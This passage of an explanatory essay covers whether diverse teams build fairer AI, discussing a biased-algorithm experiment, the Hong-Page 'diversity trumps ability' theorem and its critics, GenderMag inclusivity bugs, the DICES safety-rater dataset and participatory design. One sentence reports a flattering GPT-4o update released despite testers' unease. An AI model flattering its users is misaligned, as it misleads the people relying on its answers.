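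Biased data caused most of the algorithms' bias. About a third of the benefit of representative data was indirect, because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to the incentives the researchers offered. Women and members of minorities did not write measurably less biased algorithms than other engineers. Neither did engineers who showed little implicit bias about gender and careers on a psychological test.

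The sample limits what these results can show. About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp, where the task was a graded homework assignment, and they had worked for an average of 1.2 years. The rest were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience. The sample was 71 per cent male, and its ethnic makeup was 52 per cent East Asian, 28 per cent white, 15 per cent Indian and about 5 per cent Black or Latino. Only about 20 of the 400 engineers were therefore Black or Latino, or about five in each experimental group, so the study could easily have missed a difference between them and the others.

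Cowgill and colleagues describe their sample as slightly more diverse than American software engineers as a whole. The experiment ran from May 2019 to January 2020, according to its registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), so the sample is a rough guide to who was building AI then but may not represent the workforce now.

The design of the task matters even more than the sample. The researchers chose what to predict and supplied the data, and the engineers worked alone, so they could not object that a maths test was the wrong target, ask for data on missing groups or point out a problem in a colleague's work. The experiment is therefore good evidence against expecting a woman to write fairer code simply because she is a woman, but much weaker evidence about whether a diverse team would choose a better label, the decision that went wrong in the health-spending algorithm.

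### What averaging can remove

Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers' prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly among men. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men, even though the women's algorithms were no better individually.

Suppose two engineers' errors each have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter, and the correlation between them is ρ. The variance of the average of the two errors is

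(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

A second opinion is worth more when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. For example, if two men's errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates leaves 90 per cent of the error variance, compared with 60 per cent for a man and a woman whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. These correlations are invented, but the same arithmetic explains why a panel of nine language models could be worth little more than two independent votes.

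Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If biased data lead two engineers to underestimate women's scores by five points, the average will also be five points too low. Since the data caused most of the bias in this experiment, mixing engineers who all use the same data should leave much of that bias in place.

The second engineer also has to be reasonably accurate. If the second engineer's errors are uncorrelated with the first's but have three times the variance, the average has a variance of (σ² + 3σ²)/4 = σ², the same as the first engineer's alone.

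A company gets this benefit only if it builds several models and combines them, but development teams often build one model together. The benefit may also shrink when engineers have the same language model write their code, because their code could then contain the same mistakes even if their backgrounds differ.

### Whether diversity trumps ability

Working together can achieve more than averaging, because one person may be able to continue where another gets stuck. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that combining different problem-solving tools can therefore do more than spread risk. Hong and Page (2004) go further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, concluding that "diversity trumps ability". Advocates of diverse teams often cite this result.

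*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible solutions and three problem solvers. Each solver starts from some solution and either finds a better one or stays put.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
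| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75 over the four starting points, compared with 0.69 for each of the others. A team of identical copies of Solver 1 does no better than 0.75, because the copies all get stuck at b. But Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. Starting from a, for example, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 continues to c, and Solver 1 then reaches d.

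The theorem generalises this. It assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that every solution except the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is the best on average. Under these assumptions, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that a team of N₁ solvers picked at random will outperform a team of the best N₁ solvers out of N. The proof makes both numbers large enough that the random team contains every type of solver and so never gets stuck, while the other team consists entirely of copies of the best solver.

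In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem almost restates its assumptions. She illustrates the proof with six solvers and a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver more than 50 times, so the "best 50" are 50 copies of one solver. All six solvers together unsurprisingly beat one of them, and an employer cannot hire 50 copies of an applicant. Thompson also found that the theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, though adding an assumption repairs it.

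Hong and Page supported the theorem with a simulation that did not need copies of solvers. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 on a circle. Each solver could jump ahead by three distances, chosen from 1 to 12, and moved whenever a jump led to a higher value. The solvers took turns until none could find a higher value. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for teams of the ten best. The best solvers tended to get stuck in the same places because they had similar sets of jumps.

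Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, because teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random team. Two replies defend the original work. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* argues that the random teams succeeded because they were diverse, and that the dispute shows the need for a better measure of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds the point about randomness valuable.

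Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, take a position between the two sides. They accept the proof and agree that it depends on diversity, but point out that it shows only that suitable team sizes exist, which doesn't help with hiring a real team. They also explain the simulation. In nearly half of their runs, the random team's members together had all 12 possible jumps, so the team could search every option. The values on the circle were also random, so an expert had no pattern to learn.

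When they added a pattern, the best solvers usually won. Ability mattered most for small teams and simple patterns, while random teams had a slight advantage when teams were larger and patterns more complex. Grim, Singer and colleagues likewise found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the result depends on how random the problem is, and they advise against reading it too broadly. A fair conclusion is that a team can benefit from a weaker member who knows something the others don't, but that difference alone is not enough. In the small example, Solver 3 behaves differently from Solver 1 but adds nothing, because both get stuck at b.

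The theorem also does not directly support the case for inclusive AI teams, because it concerns functional diversity, meaning differences in how people approach a problem. Hong and Page think it plausible that race, gender or age influences these differences, but their model does not show it. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing different concepts of diversity leads to unjustified inferences.

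The theorem also assumes that every solver values solutions the same way, so the whole team recognises an improvement when someone finds one. That assumption fails when the objective has a blind spot. If a team judges health algorithms by how well they predict spending, a member who proposes predicting illness instead will appear to have made the algorithm worse.

### Getting a warning taken seriously

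Noticing a fault is not enough, because someone still has to persuade colleagues that it matters. OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, and British police chiefs lowered their match threshold again despite knowing about the bias.

Women in software may start with less credibility. Craig and Van Effenterre (2024), in *Decoding Gender Bias*, analysed 60,000 mock video interviews on a platform for software engineers. Women's average ratings for code quality and problem solving were 12 per cent of a standard deviation lower than men's, and half of that gap remained after the researchers accounted for automated measures of coding performance. The gap is small, and the study concerns interviews rather than warnings about a product. But such ratings influence hiring and promotion, and therefore who makes decisions.

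A varied team can make disagreement either easier or harder. People tend to conform to members of their own demographic group, and according to *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the mere presence of people from other groups reduces that pressure. But Hong and Page cite research showing that teams with diverse identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the team works, so a manager who wants more objections has to do more than change who is on the team.

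### Three product teams and an imagined user

Teams can also look for blind spots by imagining a user unlike themselves. In GenderMag, a design method from Oregon State University, a team goes through its product step by step and asks what an invented user would do at each point and why. One of these users, Abi, avoids risk, is less confident with computers than their peers and likes to read everything before acting. These traits are more common among women, though many men share them.

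In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025) watched three teams use the method on their own AI products: a system that explains a game-playing AI, a tool that warns grape growers of frost damage, and a prototype for scheduling irrigation. Together the teams had 13 members, nine men and four women. They found 83 inclusivity bugs, which are faults in how a product presents its AI that put some users at a particular disadvantage.

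| What the user would not know | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI's output means | 27 | 14 |
| Why the information is worth their time | 19 | 10 |
| What to do with the information | 12 | 8 |
| How the AI's inputs relate to its output | 9 | 7 |
| Details needed to use or trust the output | 9 | 4 |
| What has changed since the last output | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 83 | 47 |

The fixes were often simple, such as a legend for a chart or an icon showing when to irrigate. In a separate experiment, 69 people with no formal AI background used either the original game system or the improved one. Those who used the improved version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better but were no better at predicting its next move. Gender equity in understanding was 45 per cent higher with the improved version.

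The method had a blind spot about users who distrust the AI. In their first five sessions, the teams found 54 bugs but never considered that Abi might be such a user. After one team pointed out that an AI can be wrong, the researchers added a question about users who doubt its output. The frost team then discovered that its product, already in use across a US state, gave these users nothing to do next. One member said that distrust "really isn't something that had ever occurred to me at all".

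This is encouraging evidence that mostly male teams can find faults affecting people unlike themselves if something prompts them to look. But the study had no comparison group, the teams volunteered, and one or two researchers helped them look for bugs. Only the game team's fixes were tested with users. The method dealt with what users see, so it would not have found a biased label or a gap in the training data. The study also did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones.

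### Raters who disagree

Recruiting a wider range of people to rate a model's answers is easier than changing the development team, and it changes the specification directly. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports how 123 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers recruited similar numbers from several age and ethnic groups and kept the ratings of 104 people after removing careless work. Most rating projects collect only three to five opinions per conversation, too few to show whether a disagreement is between groups or between individuals.

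By one measure, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than members of other groups did. By two other measures, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least, so the results do not simply show that one group is more sensitive than another. Aroyo and colleagues also cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from people in neither group. Models trained on the different ratings performed differently, so the choice of raters can affect the finished system.

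Recruiting varied raters does little if developers then take a majority vote. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the rater pool, and all its members see a threat in a conversation that everyone else considers safe. A random panel of five has a 59 per cent chance of including none of them. The chance that they form a majority is less than 1 per cent, so the conversation will almost always be labelled safe. Keeping the full distribution of votes, as DICES does, preserves any objection from the group. Developers still have to decide how much weight to give it, since an unusual rating may be a mistake.

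The conversations in DICES came from red-teamers, people asked to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers. Aroyo and colleagues compared raters, not red-teamers, so their results do not show whether a more varied group of red-teamers would provoke more kinds of failure. Outsiders found harms in Twitter's cropping model that the company had missed, which is some reason to expect that it would.

### Participation and power

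A company can also involve the people its system will affect. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists several reasons to do so, including learning from people's expertise, making the process fairer and giving more influence to those who have little. These aims need different arrangements. A patient who tells designers she misses appointments because she has no car gives them useful information even if they make every decision, but she needs some power over the hospital if she wants to stop it from using an algorithm.

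Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to make a project look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation:

- Work, such as labelling images or producing data by using a website, often without pay or consent.
- Consultation, such as a workshop where designers ask for opinions but need not act on them.
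- Justice, a long-term partnership in which participants share in the decisions and the benefits.

The history of participatory design gives some support to their warning. The approach dates from the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Large American companies later adopted it for office products. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), this improved some products for consumers but was very unlikely to empower the people who took part. Consultation can therefore correct a designer's mistake without changing who makes the decisions.

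Whether that is enough depends on the fault. If HP did not know that its webcam worked badly for some customers, a few hours with a wider range of people could have revealed the problem, and the company had good reason to fix it. The police dispute over match thresholds was different because the chiefs already knew about the bias and preferred to have more leads. Asking Black women for their views would have told the chiefs little new. Giving the women, or a regulator, the power to block the lower threshold might have changed the outcome.

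Sloane and colleagues argue from history and theory and do not measure whether partnerships produce fewer errors than consultation. Partnerships also have drawbacks, because participants may disagree with each other, those with time to attend may not be typical, and a company may have to reveal trade secrets. Sloane and colleagues accept that genuine partnership is difficult in a business and recommend, at a minimum, asking for consent, paying people for their work and designing each consultation for its particular setting.

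Their most practical objection is that participation has to start again wherever conditions differ, while technology companies profit by selling one product in many places at little extra cost. The grape growers who help improve a frost warning in one state cannot speak for wheat farmers in another country. A company that expands without paying for new consultations will apply the first group's assumptions to people it never consulted.
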